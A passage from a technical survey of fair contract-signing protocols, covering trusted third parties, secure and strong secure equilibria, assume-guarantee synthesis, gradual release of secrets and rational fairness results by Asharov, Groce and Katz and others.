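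Bob's position is less secure because he cannot abort. Suppose that he most wants a mutual contract, but would rather have none than one that Alice never collects. If *x* doesn't arrive and he asks the third party to resolve, he could end up with a contract that Alice never collects, so never asking is undominated. But if Alice has already resolved without telling him, never asking means that she has a contract and he doesn't. The claim about Bob therefore assumes that a signer who is left waiting asks the third party for help.

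If the third party may stop at any time, Jamroga and colleagues give the security level for fairness as {{Bob}, {third party}}. The asymmetry between the signers comes from the order of the last two messages. When Alice reveals *x*, Bob has a complete contract and she does not. If he supports fairness, he will send *y*, and she doesn't need the third party. If only Alice supports it, her preference doesn't help her, because she has already sent everything she has and now depends on Bob or the third party.

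This level also rests on assumptions that the paper does not spell out:

- Alice has already started the exchange. Under Nash equilibrium she could otherwise defend fairness by staying out, and {Alice} would belong to the level too.
- An unreliable third party goes silent towards both signers. If it gave Alice a replacement contract and then ignored Bob, he would have nothing, however much he wanted a fair outcome.
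- A cheated signer asks for help. A third party that supports fairness still cannot help an Alice who never contacts it.

Jamroga and colleagues assert these results without proof and say they left their reviewers' fundamental remarks for a journal version. The observation about who moves last is convincing on its own, but the exact level depends on how one models the start of the exchange and the third party's failures.

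### Properties that no single run has

All these results treat an objective as a set of outcomes. This suits fairness and effectiveness, because we can tell whether a run is fair by looking at who has a contract at the end. Balance, however, depends on runs that did not take place. If Alice and Bob complete all four messages of ASW, for example, whether Alice had an advantage along the way depends on what else she could have done.

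Rationality also depends on more than one run, because a choice is rational only compared with its alternatives. Brice, Raskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* that ignoring irrational behaviour requires reasoning about sets of runs. General methods for doing so are often too slow to be practical. Jamroga and colleagues account for rationality through the solution concept, but they leave the objective as a list of acceptable outcomes.

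Melissen suggests a way to fit balance into this list. Given the whole game tree, a run is acceptable if nobody ever has a choice during it between getting the contract and preventing it. This set of runs is well defined, but it makes support harder to interpret. To support balance, Bob must prefer every run in which Alice never had this choice to every run in which she did, even if both end with the same contract.

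A third party with this preference is easier to imagine. Melissen considers a protocol by Aizatulin that adds an earlier round of promises to ASW. If a signer asks the third party to resolve with only these early promises, the third party may accept or refuse. A third party that wants to protect one signer can refuse the other's requests. To protect both, it can decide by tossing a coin, so that neither signer has a strategy that is certain to work.

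The 2014 paper treats the balance of ASW only informally. It says the protocol is balanced if neither signer can drop or delay the other's messages to the third party. This conflicts with the result of Kähler, Küsters and Wilke that ASW is unbalanced. Alice can choose between aborting and resolving without interfering with any message from an optimistic Bob.

Abuse-freeness is even further from being a property of outcomes, because it also depends on what an outsider can infer from the evidence. Two runs may end with the same contracts and give Alice the same choices, while only one gives her a promise that Charlie can check. In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing*, Chatterjee and Raman (2010) use a computer to construct protocols from requirements on individual runs, but they leave out both properties. They reason that abuse-freeness requires private contract signatures,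 which their model does not represent.

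## Signers who harm others when it costs them nothing

A Nash equilibrium rules out only deviations that benefit the player who deviates. If Bob does equally well whether or not he replies, both signing can be an equilibrium even though he has no reason to reply. Caballero-Gil and colleagues accept this, since they count honesty as an equilibrium if a cheater gains nothing. Brice and colleagues criticize the rational exchange of Buttyán and colleagues on this point, calling it optimistic because it assumes that nobody cheats just to hurt someone else. In the coin payment, withholding the second half coin leaves Alice's payoff unchanged but lowers Bob's from 1 to −2, so she may well withhold it if she competes with him.

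### Secure equilibrium

*Games with secure equilibria* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jurdziński, 2006) assumes that each player first maximises their own payoff and then, among equally good strategies, picks one that minimises the opponent's. A Nash equilibrium is secure if neither player can lower the other's payoff by switching alone without also lowering their own. The 2006 paper deals with goals that a player either reaches or misses, and *Secure Equilibria in Weighted Games* (2014) deals with numerical payoffs.

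Suppose that in the two-message exchange, Bob gets 2 once he has Alice's signature, whether or not he replies:

| | Bob stops | Bob signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stops** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice signs** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

Both signing is a Nash equilibrium, because stopping would lower Alice's payoff to 1 and leave Bob's at 2. But it is not secure, because Bob can stop without lowering his own payoff and reduce Alice's from 2 to 0. The only secure equilibrium is for both to stop. If the signatures go through a third party, Bob gets only 1 by stopping, so he cannot harm Alice without harming himself, and both signing becomes secure.

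Both signers stopping is also a secure equilibrium in the exchange through the third party, so they still have to settle on the better one. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that when two players each have a goal they either reach or miss, one secure equilibrium is always at least as good for both players as any other.

Mizuno, Takata and Seki (2025), in *Complexity of the Existence of Constrained Secure Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, count a deviation that doesn't lower the deviator's own payoff as harmful only if it lowers another player's payoff and raises nobody else's. This rule can miss attacks on contracts with three or more signers, where a cheater may deprive one signer of a contract while helping another get one.

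### Constructing a protocol from the participants' goals

In *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing*, Chatterjee and Raman use secure equilibria to construct protocols. They begin with participants who may at any time send any message they can compose. A program then searches for restrictions on what each may send, and these restrictions are the protocol. The paper assumes that messages between the signers may get lost, but that messages to and from the third party eventually arrive.

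Each participant has a goal:

- Alice sends her promise. After that, either she gets Bob's signature, or she gets an abort token and Bob never gets her signature. If his signature comes from the third party, she must not also get an abort token.
- Bob's goal is the same with the roles reversed, but it applies only once he has received Alice's promise.
- The third party answers requests and treats the signers alike. It either gives both a contract and neither an abort token, or both an abort token and neither a contract.

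If all three reach their goals, the exchange is fair.

Requiring only that everyone reaches their goal if everyone follows the rules is too weak. Under this fully cooperative requirement, the program would accept a protocol in which the signers exchange promises and then each ask the third party for the other's signature. Bob can cheat by going to the third party as soon as he has Alice's promise, without sending his own. He gets her signature, but she cannot resolve because she never received his promise.

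The fully competitive version requires each participant's rules to secure that participant's goal whatever the other two do. No protocol meets this requirement. If Bob sends his promise, the third party can secretly give Alice a contract and then send both signers abort tokens. If he sends nothing and waits, Alice can wait too, and he gets neither a contract nor an abort token.

Assume-guarantee synthesis, which Chatterjee and Henzinger (2007), in *Assume-guarantee synthesis*, introduced, lies between the two. Write φ_A, φ_B and φ_T for the goals of Alice, Bob and the third party. Alice's rules must ensure

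(φ_B ∧ φ_T) ⇒ φ_A

whatever Bob and the third party do. In other words, they can make her miss her goal only if at least one of them misses their own. The same must hold for Bob and for the third party, and all three must reach their goals if they all follow the rules. The solutions correspond to secure equilibria of a game with three players.

On its own, Alice's condition would still hold if Bob could reach his goal while making both Alice and the third party miss theirs, because the left side of the formula would be false. Chatterjee and Raman rule this out by proving that in every solution, the third party follows rules that prevent the signers from making it miss its goal. Under these rules, the first request settles the outcome, the third party sends the result to both signers, and afterwards it only repeats itself or stays silent. Therefore, no group of participants can make someone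 else miss their goal while everyone in the group reaches their own.

Some solutions are useless, such as one in which Alice always sends her promise and then aborts while Bob does nothing. Chatterjee and Raman therefore also require that at least one run end with an exchange of signatures.

The search also found no solution without a third party, which confirms Even and Yacobi's impossibility result for this set of messages. If there is a third party but neither signer can resolve, every run ends in an abort, because Alice can't risk sending her signature. If Alice can't abort, she is stuck when her promise gets lost. Bob doesn't need the right to resolve if Alice always acts within a limited time, because the third party informs both signers.

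### Verdicts on existing protocols

The Kremer-Markowitch protocol is a solution, so a program could have found it. The signers exchange the usual four messages. The third party sends the result to both signers on the first request and ignores all later requests.

The certified e-mail protocol of Asokan, Shoup and Waidner is not a solution, and Chatterjee and Raman describe two known attacks on it. In one, Bob resolves as soon as he has Alice's first message, without replying to her. When she asks for an abort, the third party invites her to resolve instead, but she can't do so without Bob's reply. In the other, Alice resolves and then aborts, so she gets her evidence but Bob doesn't get his. Neither attack works on the ASW contract signing protocol, whose third party answers a late abort request with the replacement contract.

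GJM also fails the test, but for a less worrying reason. Suppose Bob goes silent after receiving Alice's signature, and she resolves. Both signers then have a contract, but the third party has sent one only to Alice, so it misses its goal of treating them alike. The ASW contract signing protocol would fail in the same way, since its third party also answers only the signer who asks. Chatterjee and Raman acknowledge that one could choose a weaker goal for the third party. Failing the test therefore doesn't by itself show that a signer is in danger.

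In all these protocols, only Alice can abort. Chatterjee and Raman used their solutions to design a protocol in which Bob can abort too. When he asks to abort, the third party first asks Alice whether she wants to resolve. If she says yes in time, both get a contract. Otherwise, both get abort tokens. The protocol requires a known limit on delays between the signers and the third party, which the other protocols do not need. It also assumes that the third party always follows its rules.

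### Alliances that keep their own members safe

Chatterjee and Raman wrote goals for two signers and one third party. Brice and colleagues developed a framework for any number of participants and any alliance among them. The designer begins with a protocol challenge, which has four parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agents | the participants, including any third party |
| Behaviours | what each agent is able to do |
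| Wronging conditions | for each agent, the outcomes in which that agent is wronged |
| Correctness condition | the outcomes that the protocol should produce, in none of which anyone is wronged |

Rules often leave details open, such as exactly how long to wait, so a protocol is a set of permitted combinations of behaviours. An alliance has an attack if, while everyone outside it follows the protocol, it can cause an outcome in which an outsider is wronged but no member is. A protocol is safe if no alliance has an attack.

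An agent's wronging condition defines what counts as an attack on it and which outcomes it would refuse to accept when attacking others. In a simple exchange, Alice is wronged if she gives up her item and gets nothing. The framework models trust in the third party by counting it as wronged whenever Alice or Bob is, so it never joins an alliance against either of them.

Brice and colleagues connect safety to a new kind of equilibrium, the strong secure equilibrium, in which no coalition can make someone outside it worse off while leaving all its members at least as well off as before. They turn a protocol challenge into a game by giving each agent a payoff of 0 if wronged and 1 otherwise. They prove that a protocol is safe exactly when every combination of behaviours it permits is a strong secure equilibrium in which everyone gets 1.

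In a safe protocol, no coalition has an attack, not even the empty one, so nobody is wronged if everyone follows the rules. Everyone therefore starts with 1. A coalition that harms an outsider without harming its own members must keep them all at 1 and lower the outsider to 0, which is exactly an attack.

A strong secure equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, because its definition does not cover deviations that hurt nobody. Suppose Alice stops and Bob signs in the exchange through the third party. This is a strong secure equilibrium because neither signer can hurt the other, but it is not a Nash equilibrium because Alice could raise both payoffs from 1 to 2 by signing. This does not affect the theorem, because everyone there already has the highest possible payoff.

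### The network as a player

Attackers may benefit from delayed messages, so Brice and colleagues treat the network as an agent that is never wronged and will help anyone. It is only required to deliver every message eventually. A finite game that allows delays of any length also contains runs in which a message never arrives, and these runs must not count as attacks. They therefore give the network a payoff of 0 and everyone else 1 whenever it fails to deliver a message. For example, if it delivers Bob's item to Alice but never delivers hers to him, Bob does not count as wronged.

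A proposal to treat a failure to deliver as the network's wronging condition was considered but rejected, because a wronging condition limits only what an agent will accept in order to help an attack, whereas the network has to deliver messages in all circumstances.

In one of their examples, the rules require Alice to send her item after 1 to 7 units of time, Bob to send his after 3 to 12, and the network to deliver each item within 6. The exchange then takes at most 18 units, and neither signer calls the third party before then. If the network is slower, a signer may have to call the third party. The exchange then fails the correctness condition, which does not allow the third party's help, but it remains safe.

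### Three agents who need no third party

Two agents cannot safely exchange one item each without a third party. Brice and colleagues show that three agents, Alice, Bob and Carol, can exchange items safely without a third party if they keep exchanging forever. Each has an endless supply of items for each of the other two. An agent is wronged if someone scams them by taking an item without sending one in return. An agent who has scammed nobody is also wronged if the exchanges stop.

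Each agent in turn serves as go-between for the other two and can hold their items until both have arrived. If anyone breaks the rules, the others stop dealing with them. Suppose it is Carol's turn:

- If Alice sends nothing, Carol does not give her Bob's item.
- If Carol helps Alice by passing on Bob's item anyway, Bob stops dealing with both. Alice has scammed him, so she is not wronged. But Carol has scammed nobody and has lost her exchanges with Bob, so she is wronged and has no reason to help.
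- If Carol keeps both items, she loses both partners. This doesn't count as a scam in the model, because the items were not meant for her, so she is wronged again.

The agents have to take turns, because if Bob sent one item to Alice through Carol and another to Carol through Alice at the same time, Alice and Carol could help each other steal both. Each would then have scammed him without being wronged herself.

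The protocol also relies on Bob to punish Carol, although he loses his future exchanges with her by doing so. In the model he has nothing more to lose, because he has already been wronged. A real Bob might prefer to forgive her, and if Carol expects this, she can safely help Alice. Brice and colleagues assume that attackers never sacrifice themselves, but they explicitly allow protocols in which a defender accepts being wronged in order to punish someone else.

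The equilibria that Mizuno and colleagues construct have the same weakness. The players follow an agreed path, and if one leaves it, all the others retaliate, even if this makes some of them miss their own goals. A subgame-perfect version of secure equilibrium would rule out such threats. *Existence of Secure Equilibrium in Multi-Player Games with Perfect Information* (2014) proves that ordinary secure equilibria exist in a large class of games with many players, but leaves open whether subgame-perfect ones do too.

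### Modelling and checking real protocols

Brice and colleagues also modelled an optimistic protocol by Zhou and Gollmann, in which Alice sends Bob a message and both want evidence of it. She sends the encrypted message, he acknowledges it, she sends the key, and he acknowledges that too. If his second acknowledgement does not arrive, she can give the key to the third party before an agreed deadline. The third party then publishes the key with a confirmation that completes the evidence for both.

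Alice is wronged if Bob gets complete evidence and she never does, and Bob is wronged in the reverse case. According to Brice and colleagues, the conditions that Kremer and Raskin checked for this protocol amount to requiring a strong secure equilibrium. Kremer and Raskin had to work out by hand which coalitions to consider, whereas the new framework covers all of them automatically. The framework still detects only the harms that the designer has listed. A signer who waits forever is not wronged if the other has no evidence either, so this model would not reveal a failure of timeliness.

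To check a protocol, a program combines the game with an automaton that describes the rules. It then looks for two runs, the first of which has everyone following the rules. The second departs from the first only through the moves of some coalition, and it leaves someone outside the coalition worse off but no one inside it. If the program finds such a pair, the protocol is unsafe.

The difficulty depends on how one expresses the agents' goals. In a parity game, numbers attached to the states determine who wins. In an ω-regular game, each agent has a separate automaton that reads the run and determines whether that agent wins.

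| Question | Parity game | ω-regular game |
|---|---|---|
| Is a protocol safe, if one automaton describes all the rules? | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Is it safe, if each agent has a separate automaton? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a safe protocol with a given result exist? | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE-complete problems need only moderate memory but probably exponential time, and EXPTIME-complete problems certainly need exponential time. In the easiest case, at the top left, the time grows only with the square of the game's size if the number of agents is fixed. But the game can be enormous, because each state records which messages the agents have sent. The model of Baum-Waidner and Waidner's protocol with three signers has about 80 possible messages and so up to about 10²⁴ combinations, although the rules exclude many of them.

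In a wider study of equilibria in graph games, Brice gives the same complexity for the existence problem for strong secure equilibria. Mizuno and colleagues studied the corresponding problem for ordinary secure equilibria, in which only one player deviates. Their algorithm for parity games also needs only polynomial memory, but they did not establish whether the problem is as hard as it is for coalitions.

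Like Mocha, all these methods assume that every player sees the whole game. Brice and colleagues argue that this assumption is right for attackers, because an attacker without the information could still guess correctly. It is less suitable for honest agents, because their rules could then depend on information they don't have.

### Attackers who accept a loss

Secure equilibrium protects Alice from harm that leaves Bob's payoff unchanged, but not from harm that lowers it slightly. If Bob gets 1.99 instead of 2 by stopping in the small signing game, signing by both becomes a secure equilibrium, even though he can still take 2 from Alice by giving up 0.01. A designer who worries about spite is unlikely to want the verdict to depend on such a small difference.

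Attackers may also sacrifice themselves for one another. Baum-Waidner and Waidner's protocol is meant to protect an honest signer even if all the others are dishonest. In the basic model by Brice and colleagues, a signer is wronged if they have sent someone a final promise, which counts as a signature, without obtaining a full contract. An alliance's actions therefore do not count as an attack if they leave one of its own members wronged. By this standard, the four-signer attack in which two cheaters help one of the two honest signers against the other, and get no contract themselves, would not count.

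Brice and colleagues offer two ways to include such attackers. In the first, a signer who has a full contract can point to a victim, and only signers who have been pointed to can count as wronged. Other attackers can then sacrifice themselves to help the signer who has the contract. In the second, an extra agent called the ghost marks the victims. This version also covers pure spite, because no attacker needs to get a contract. A condition on the ghost can limit how many attackers may sacrifice themselves. Without such a limit, the signers' motives no longer matter, and the question is again only whether dishonest signers can harm an honest one.

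Side payments raise a similar problem because a compensated accomplice no longer makes a sacrifice. Suppose that Alice can steal an item worth 10 from Bob with Carol's help, but both would then lose their future exchanges with him, which are worth 6 to Alice and 3 to Carol. If Alice pays Carol 3.5, each gains 0.5. Such a deal is possible whenever the stolen item is worth more than the two accomplices' future exchanges with the victim combined. The endless exchange is therefore safest when the items have similar values and the agents care about the distant future.

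It also matters that the exchanges have no known end. If Carol knows that she is handling the last one, she loses nothing by helping Alice, because she has no future business with Bob to protect. Most contracts are closer to this case. People who sell a house, for example, rarely expect to trade with the same buyer again.

Some attackers, such as a competitor who wants Alice's deal to fail, have motives outside the exchange. Brice and colleagues can model such a person as another agent, who will join any alliance if nothing in the exchange can wrong them. But the designer has to know that such a person might exist and which signers might secretly be working for them.

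The third party's loyalty is also an assumption about its interests. Brice and colleagues give the example of a ride-sharing app, which drivers and passengers can trust because the company would lose customers if it cheated them. This reasoning is convincing for ordinary fares, but a company that handles large contracts might gain more from one betrayal than from its future business.

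## Rational signers without a third party

Signers who doubt a third party's loyalty may prefer to do without one. Even and Yacobi's proof rules out fairness when a single message decides the exchange, so designers have split the decisive step into many small ones. Whether this helps depends on how much a signer can gain from being slightly ahead in the exchange.

### Releasing secrets bit by bit

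In gradual release, each signer holds a secret that completes the contract, and they take turns revealing one bit at a time. If Bob stops right after receiving a bit, he is one bit ahead. Both can still try every combination of the missing bits, but each missing bit doubles the work, so Alice needs about twice as long as Bob. This protection takes many messages. *Fair Secure Two-Party Computation* (2003) gives 80 rounds as a typical length for the final stage.

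A factor of two matters little if the signers have similar computers. But suppose Bob can test a billion combinations per second and Alice only a million. If he stops when he lacks 40 bits and she lacks 41, he will finish within about 18 minutes, while she may need 25 days.

Bob also needs to know that the bits he receives are genuine. The protocol of Even, Goldreich and Lempel handles this with pairs of secrets, as Norman and Shmatikov (2006), in *Analysis of Probabilistic Contract Signing*, explain:

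1. Each signer creates *n* pairs of secrets and publishes the contract encrypted under each secret. Alice is bound once Bob knows both secrets in any one of her pairs, and the same rule applies to him.
2. For every pair, the signers use oblivious transfer, a procedure that gives the recipient one of two secrets at random without revealing to the sender which one.
3. Alice sends the first bit of all her secrets, then Bob sends the first bit of all his. They repeat this for the second bit, and so on to the last.

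After step 2, Bob has one secret from each of Alice's pairs. These secrets let him check the bits she sends later, though they do not bind her. To stop him from ever completing a pair, she would have to falsify at least one secret in every pair, and each time there is an even chance that he already has that secret. With 20 pairs, her chance of escaping notice is about one in a million.

### How far ahead the winner gets

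Norman and Shmatikov analysed this protocol with PRISM, a model checker that computes how likely a system is to reach a given state. Their model records how many bits of each secret each signer knows. According to PRISM's *Probabilistic Contract Signing Protocol*, the model has 28,830 states for five pairs of two-bit secrets and about 6 × 10¹⁴ for twenty pairs of eight-bit secrets.

Analysis with PRISM showed that Bob completes a pair before Alice with probability 1. In the last round, Alice sends the final bit of all her secrets before Bob sends the final bit of any of his. If he quits then, she has one full secret from each of his pairs and all but one bit of the other. She can try both values of the missing bit, so Bob's lead is tiny, although she may wait a while before she realises that he has quit. Norman and Shmatikov are more concerned that Alice is always the one at a disadvantage.

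They tried three other orders for the messages in step 3. The probabilities below are the limits as the number of pairs grows.

| Order of messages | Bob completes a pair first | Alice completes a pair first |
|---|---|---|
| Original: Alice sends one bit of every secret, then Bob does | 1 | 0 |
| EGL2: for each bit position, they exchange bits of the first secrets in the pairs, then of the second secrets | 1 | 0 |
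| EGL3: they finish all the first secrets before starting the second ones, and alternate after every single bit | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| EGL4: like EGL3, but Alice sends a bit of one secret, Bob sends a bit of *n* secrets, and Alice sends a bit of her other *n* − 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The figures for EGL3 depend on which signer completes a pair of secrets first. When a signer receives the final bit of the first secret in a pair, there is a one-half chance that oblivious transfer has already supplied the second, which completes the pair. This is like two people taking turns to toss a coin until one gets heads, with Bob going first. In EGL4, Bob has one toss and then Alice has *n*, so if he gets tails, she almost certainly gets heads.

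A drawback of EGL4 is that when Alice wins, she has to wait for Bob to send the rest of his batch before she continues. The wait grows with the number of pairs, but the signers can avoid it by putting consecutive bits into one message. EGL4 does not remove the lead, but gives both signers an equal chance of having it. Norman and Shmatikov consider this the best possible result when messages are not simultaneous, since one signer must finish first.

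### Releasing probability instead of bits

Two other protocols that Norman and Shmatikov studied also proceed in small steps, but need some outside help. In Rabin's *Transaction protection by beacons*, a third party publishes a random number between 1 and *N* every day. The signers pick a future date and exchange signed statements of the form "I am committed if the number on that date is 1", then 2, and so on. If Bob stops after receiving Alice's statement for some number, she is committed and he is not only if that number comes up, which has probability 1/*N*. Reducing this risk to one in a thousand takes 2,000 messages.

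In *A Fair Protocol for Signing Contracts*, Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues have the signers exchange statements that the contract is valid with probability *p* and raise *p* step by step. If one of them stops, the other can take the latest statement to a judge. After a cutoff date, the judge draws a random number between 0 and 1 and declares the contract binding on both if the number is at most *p*.

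Waiting for the cutoff date violates timeliness, so Norman and Shmatikov tested a version in which the judge rules at once. Bob can exploit it by calling the judge after Alice's first message, delaying the verdict to her, and continuing the exchange. The judge keeps the same random number for the contract but does not remember earlier verdicts, so Bob can submit each new statement until one succeeds. If Alice raises *p* by 10% at each step and Bob by 1%, the judge's number usually falls within one of her steps, and Bob can then have the contract enforced but she cannot. In one set of runs, the probability of this was about 0.92, compared with 0.1 in the original protocol. The judge could prevent the attack by storing the first verdict, as the third party in ASW does, but would have to keep every verdict forever.

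### Fairness as never stopping early

Rational signers must decide whether a small lead is worth taking. In *Towards a Game Theoretic View of Secure Computation*, Asharov, Canetti and Hazay (2011) study two parties who compute results from their private inputs. In an exchange, each party's result is the other's input. Each knows that the other's input is one of two values, so a blind guess is right half the time. Before every message, a party can continue or stop. If either stops, both must immediately commit to a guess. A party gets 1 if only its own answer is right, −1 if only the other's is right, and 0 otherwise.

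The usual Nash equilibrium does not suit this game because it allows players unlimited computing power, which Bob could use to forge Alice's signature. Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen illustrate the problem in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (2010) with a game in which Alice picks a number *x* and sends *f*(*x*), where *f* is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bob wins if he replies with *x*. He wins in every ordinary Nash equilibrium, since a correct reply always exists. If the players have only realistic computing power, it is stable for both to choose at random, because Bob has almost no chance of finding *x*.

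In a computational Nash equilibrium, therefore, all strategies run in polynomial time, and no party can gain more than a negligible amount by switching to another such strategy. A gain is negligible if, as the cryptographic keys get longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in their length. Asharov and colleagues call a protocol fair if never stopping early is a computational Nash equilibrium for every suitable choice of the possible inputs.

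They compare this with a cryptographic definition in which an attacker with arbitrary motives decides when to stop, and the attacker's average score on the same scale must be at most negligible. They prove the two definitions equivalent for protocols that compute the right results. The payoffs help explain this equivalence, because they already make each party want exactly what an attacker on fairness wants. Both definitions are also equivalent to a strict form of gradual release, in which no round raises a party's chance of guessing its result by more than a negligible amount. Earlier cryptographic definitions were stricter and required a moment at which both parties go from knowing nothing about their results to knowing them completely.

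### Why every small lead is too large

Under these payoffs, a party that stops gets, on average, its own chance of being right minus the other party's. Finishing yields 0, so stopping is better whenever this difference is positive and not negligible.

This makes fairness impossible for useful protocols. Suppose Alice and Bob exchange 100 messages, and each has a 1/2 chance of being right at the start and is certain to be right at the end. If each message only raised its recipient's chance to the other party's current level, neither chance would ever exceed 1/2. The leads that messages give their recipients must therefore add up to at least 1/2, so at least one message puts its recipient ahead by half a percentage point or more. More messages make the lead smaller, but with a polynomial number of them it never becomes negligible. Asharov and colleagues proved that no such protocol is fair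 if both parties get the right result with a probability noticeably above 1/2.

Fair protocols exist at or below 1/2. In one, both parties get the right result half the time and both get a wrong one the other half, and neither can tell which has happened. So Bob gains nothing by stopping after he sees his result. But few people would want a contract signing protocol that fails half the time.

### A reason to finish

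Groce and Katz (2012), in *Fair Computation with Rational Players*, objected that under these payoffs the parties have no reason to run any protocol. Each would get 0 even if a perfect third party always gave both the right result, and each would also average 0 by guessing without a protocol. The impossibility result may therefore be due more to the chosen payoffs than to the parties' rationality.

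Groce and Katz consider a case where both parties getting the right result is worth 1/2 to each instead of 0. Their example is the XOR function, which tells the parties whether their secret bits differ. If both guess, the four outcomes are equally likely.

| Outcome | Bob's payoff in Asharov and colleagues | Bob's payoff in Groce and Katz's example |
|---|---|---|
| both right | 0 | 1/2 |
| only Bob right | 1 | 1 |
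| only Alice right | −1 | −1 |
| both wrong | 0 | 0 |
| average if both guess | 0 | 1/8 |

Using the third party is now worth 1/2 and guessing only 1/8, so both parties strictly prefer to take part. Groce and Katz proved that whenever both parties have this strict preference, there is a protocol without a third party that almost always gives the right result, and following it is a computational Nash equilibrium. This holds whether a party can only stop early or can also send false messages and use a false input.

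### Hiding the round that matters

The protocol begins with a standard secure computation, in which Alice and Bob jointly produce data without revealing their inputs. This computation need not be fair, because neither party learns the result from the data. It secretly picks one round as the true round, and each round has probability *p* of being the true one if no earlier round was. It also prepares a list of values for each party. The values for rounds before the true round are random guesses, and those from the true round on are the correct result. The computation splits each value into two shares, one for each party, and a single share reveals nothing.

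In each round, Alice sends Bob the share he needs to read his next value, and then he sends her the share she needs. If one of them stops, the other uses the last value received. The computation can attach a code to each share so that the recipient can detect any change to it.

Alice cannot gain by stopping, because Bob always reads his value first. Bob gains by stopping in the true round, when he has the result and Alice does not, but he cannot tell when that is. Write *a* for his payoff from finishing, *b* for his payoff if only he is right, and *u* for the best average he can get by stopping and guessing. If he thinks that the current round is the true one with probability α, stopping is worth at most

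α*b* + (1 − α)*u*

and he prefers to continue if this is less than *a*, that is, if α < (*a* − *u*)/(*b* − *u*).

The value that Bob has just seen may raise α above *p*, because it may be more likely as a true result than as a random guess. If every possible value has a probability of at least *q* of appearing as a guess, then α is at most *p*/*q*. The designer can therefore deter him by choosing

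*p* < *q*(*a* − *u*)/(*b* − *u*).

In the XOR example, *a* = 1/2, *b* = 1, *u* = 1/8 and *q* = 1/2, so any *p* below 3/14, or about 0.21, works. With *p* = 0.2, α is at most 0.4 and stopping is worth at most 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.475, which is less than 0.5. The true round then comes after five rounds on average. With the payoffs of Asharov and colleagues, *a* and *u* are both 0, so the right side is 0 and no *p* works.

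Digital signatures do not fit this construction well. Anyone can check a signature against the public key, so Bob would recognise the true round by Alice's valid signature. To hide that round, the false values would have to be valid signatures too, but then Bob could stop in the first round with a signed contract. In the inequality, *q* is practically zero for a valid signature. The theorem avoids this problem by fixing the function independently of the key length, whereas signatures get longer as security increases. It therefore shows that rational parties can sometimes be fair to each other where malicious ones cannot, but it does not provide a contract signing protocol.

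### The last round and empty threats

An exchange can fail if both signers know which round is last, as it did for the three agents who exchange items repeatedly. Once Bob has Alice's last bit, he has no reason to send his own. Alice can foresee this and keep her last bit, which gives Bob a reason to keep the one before, and so on back to the start. Asharov and Lindell (2009), in *Utility Dependence in Correct and Fair Rational Secret Sharing*, cite a related result by Halpern and Teague that, for people who hold shares of a secret, no mechanism with a constant number of rounds has an equilibrium that survives if the players repeatedly discard weakly dominated strategies.

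Groce and Katz's protocol also has a last round, and Bob would stop in it if he knew that the true round had not come earlier. With *p* = 0.2 and 100 rounds, the chance that the first 99 are all false is about one in four billion, and a gain this small doesn't count in a computational Nash equilibrium. Players who cared about gains of any size could still reason backwards. Stopping in round 100 never hurts Bob, so Alice has no reason to send her share in that round. Round 99 then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it and to each earlier round.

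An equilibrium can also rest on an empty threat, like Alice's plan to sue at a cost greater than her loss. In Groce and Katz's protocol, Bob's payoff from stopping depends on how Alice would then guess, and they call the prescribed guesses "empty threats". In the XOR example the threat is credible, because every guess is right half the time. In other cases, Alice might do better by ignoring the prescribed guess, especially since the proof has her guess every possible output with some probability, even any she knows to be wrong. Asharov and colleagues avoid the issue by treating the guess as a fixed part of the protocol, so no choices remain after someone stops and nobody can make a threat.

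Gradwohl and colleagues explain why requiring a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which would exclude empty threats, doesn't work when computing power is limited. After Alice sends *f*(*x*), some short program contains the right *x* and prints it. Bob cannot know which program that is, and no single strategy can match the best program for every message. If we instead require good play only after most messages, some empty threats remain possible. Suppose that in the same game Alice and Bob each get 2 if both choose 0, and each lose 2 if only one does. Bob's plan never to choose 0 meets the weaker requirement, because Alice would hardly ever choose 0 at random. But if she chose 0 deliberately, he would want to choose it too.

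Gradwohl and colleagues therefore propose a threat-free Nash equilibrium. It rules out equilibria in which a player could gain by deviating because the other would not then carry out a threat, but it allows poor choices that give neither player a reason to deviate. They prove that an equilibrium is threat-free if neither player can harm the other by deviating alone and no mixture of equilibria is better for both. Groce and Katz's protocol fails the first condition because Bob can harm Alice by stopping early, so the theorem doesn't show whether the protocol is threat-free. Gradwohl and colleagues suggest that known gradual release protocols satisfy a slightly weaker requirement.

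### When the designer misjudges the payoffs

The right value of *p* depends on how much Bob wants to be the only one with the result. Suppose the designer of the XOR protocol chooses *p* = 0.2, thinking that being the only one with the result is worth 1 to Bob, when it is really worth 2. If he stops in the first round, Alice has received nothing and has to guess. If that round is the true one, stopping gives him 1.25 on average, because Alice guesses right half the time. If it is a false one, stopping gives him 0.375. Overall he gets 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.55, more than the 0.5 he would get by finishing.

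The designer could deter Bob again by choosing *p* below 1/26, but the true round would then come after more than 26 rounds on average instead of five. If being the only one with the result were worth more than 2.5 to him, no *p* would work, because he would rather guess than use even a perfect third party.

Asharov and Lindell prove that no protocol for two people who share a secret suits all payoffs, and their proof comes back to the strict test of what a cheater can do. Suppose some strategy gives Bob a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning the secret alone. If learning it alone is worth well over a thousand times as much to him as learning it together, he should try. A mechanism that works for every such payoff must therefore be safe against a Bob who cheats regardless of what he stands to lose.

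They also calculated a minimum number of rounds, which depends on a ratio β. This is the extra value of learning the secret together divided by the extra value of learning it alone, with both measured against the payoff of a party who learns nothing while the other learns the secret. If the two parties' ratios differ, β is the smaller one. The expected number of rounds must exceed 1/(8√β), even if the parties can send messages simultaneously. If the extra value of learning alone is a million times that of learning together, β is 10⁻⁶ and the parties need more than 125 rounds on average.

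A designer may also overlook a party's motive. In a mechanism by Kol and Naor, a party can stop early and leave the other with a false secret, but then does not learn the real one. Kol and Naor assumed that nobody would want this, but a competitor might. Asharov and Lindell proved that without simultaneous messages, no mechanism can deter this deception for every possible payoff, although one can if the designer knows how much the deception is worth. The danger is smaller for signers, who can recognise a false signature.

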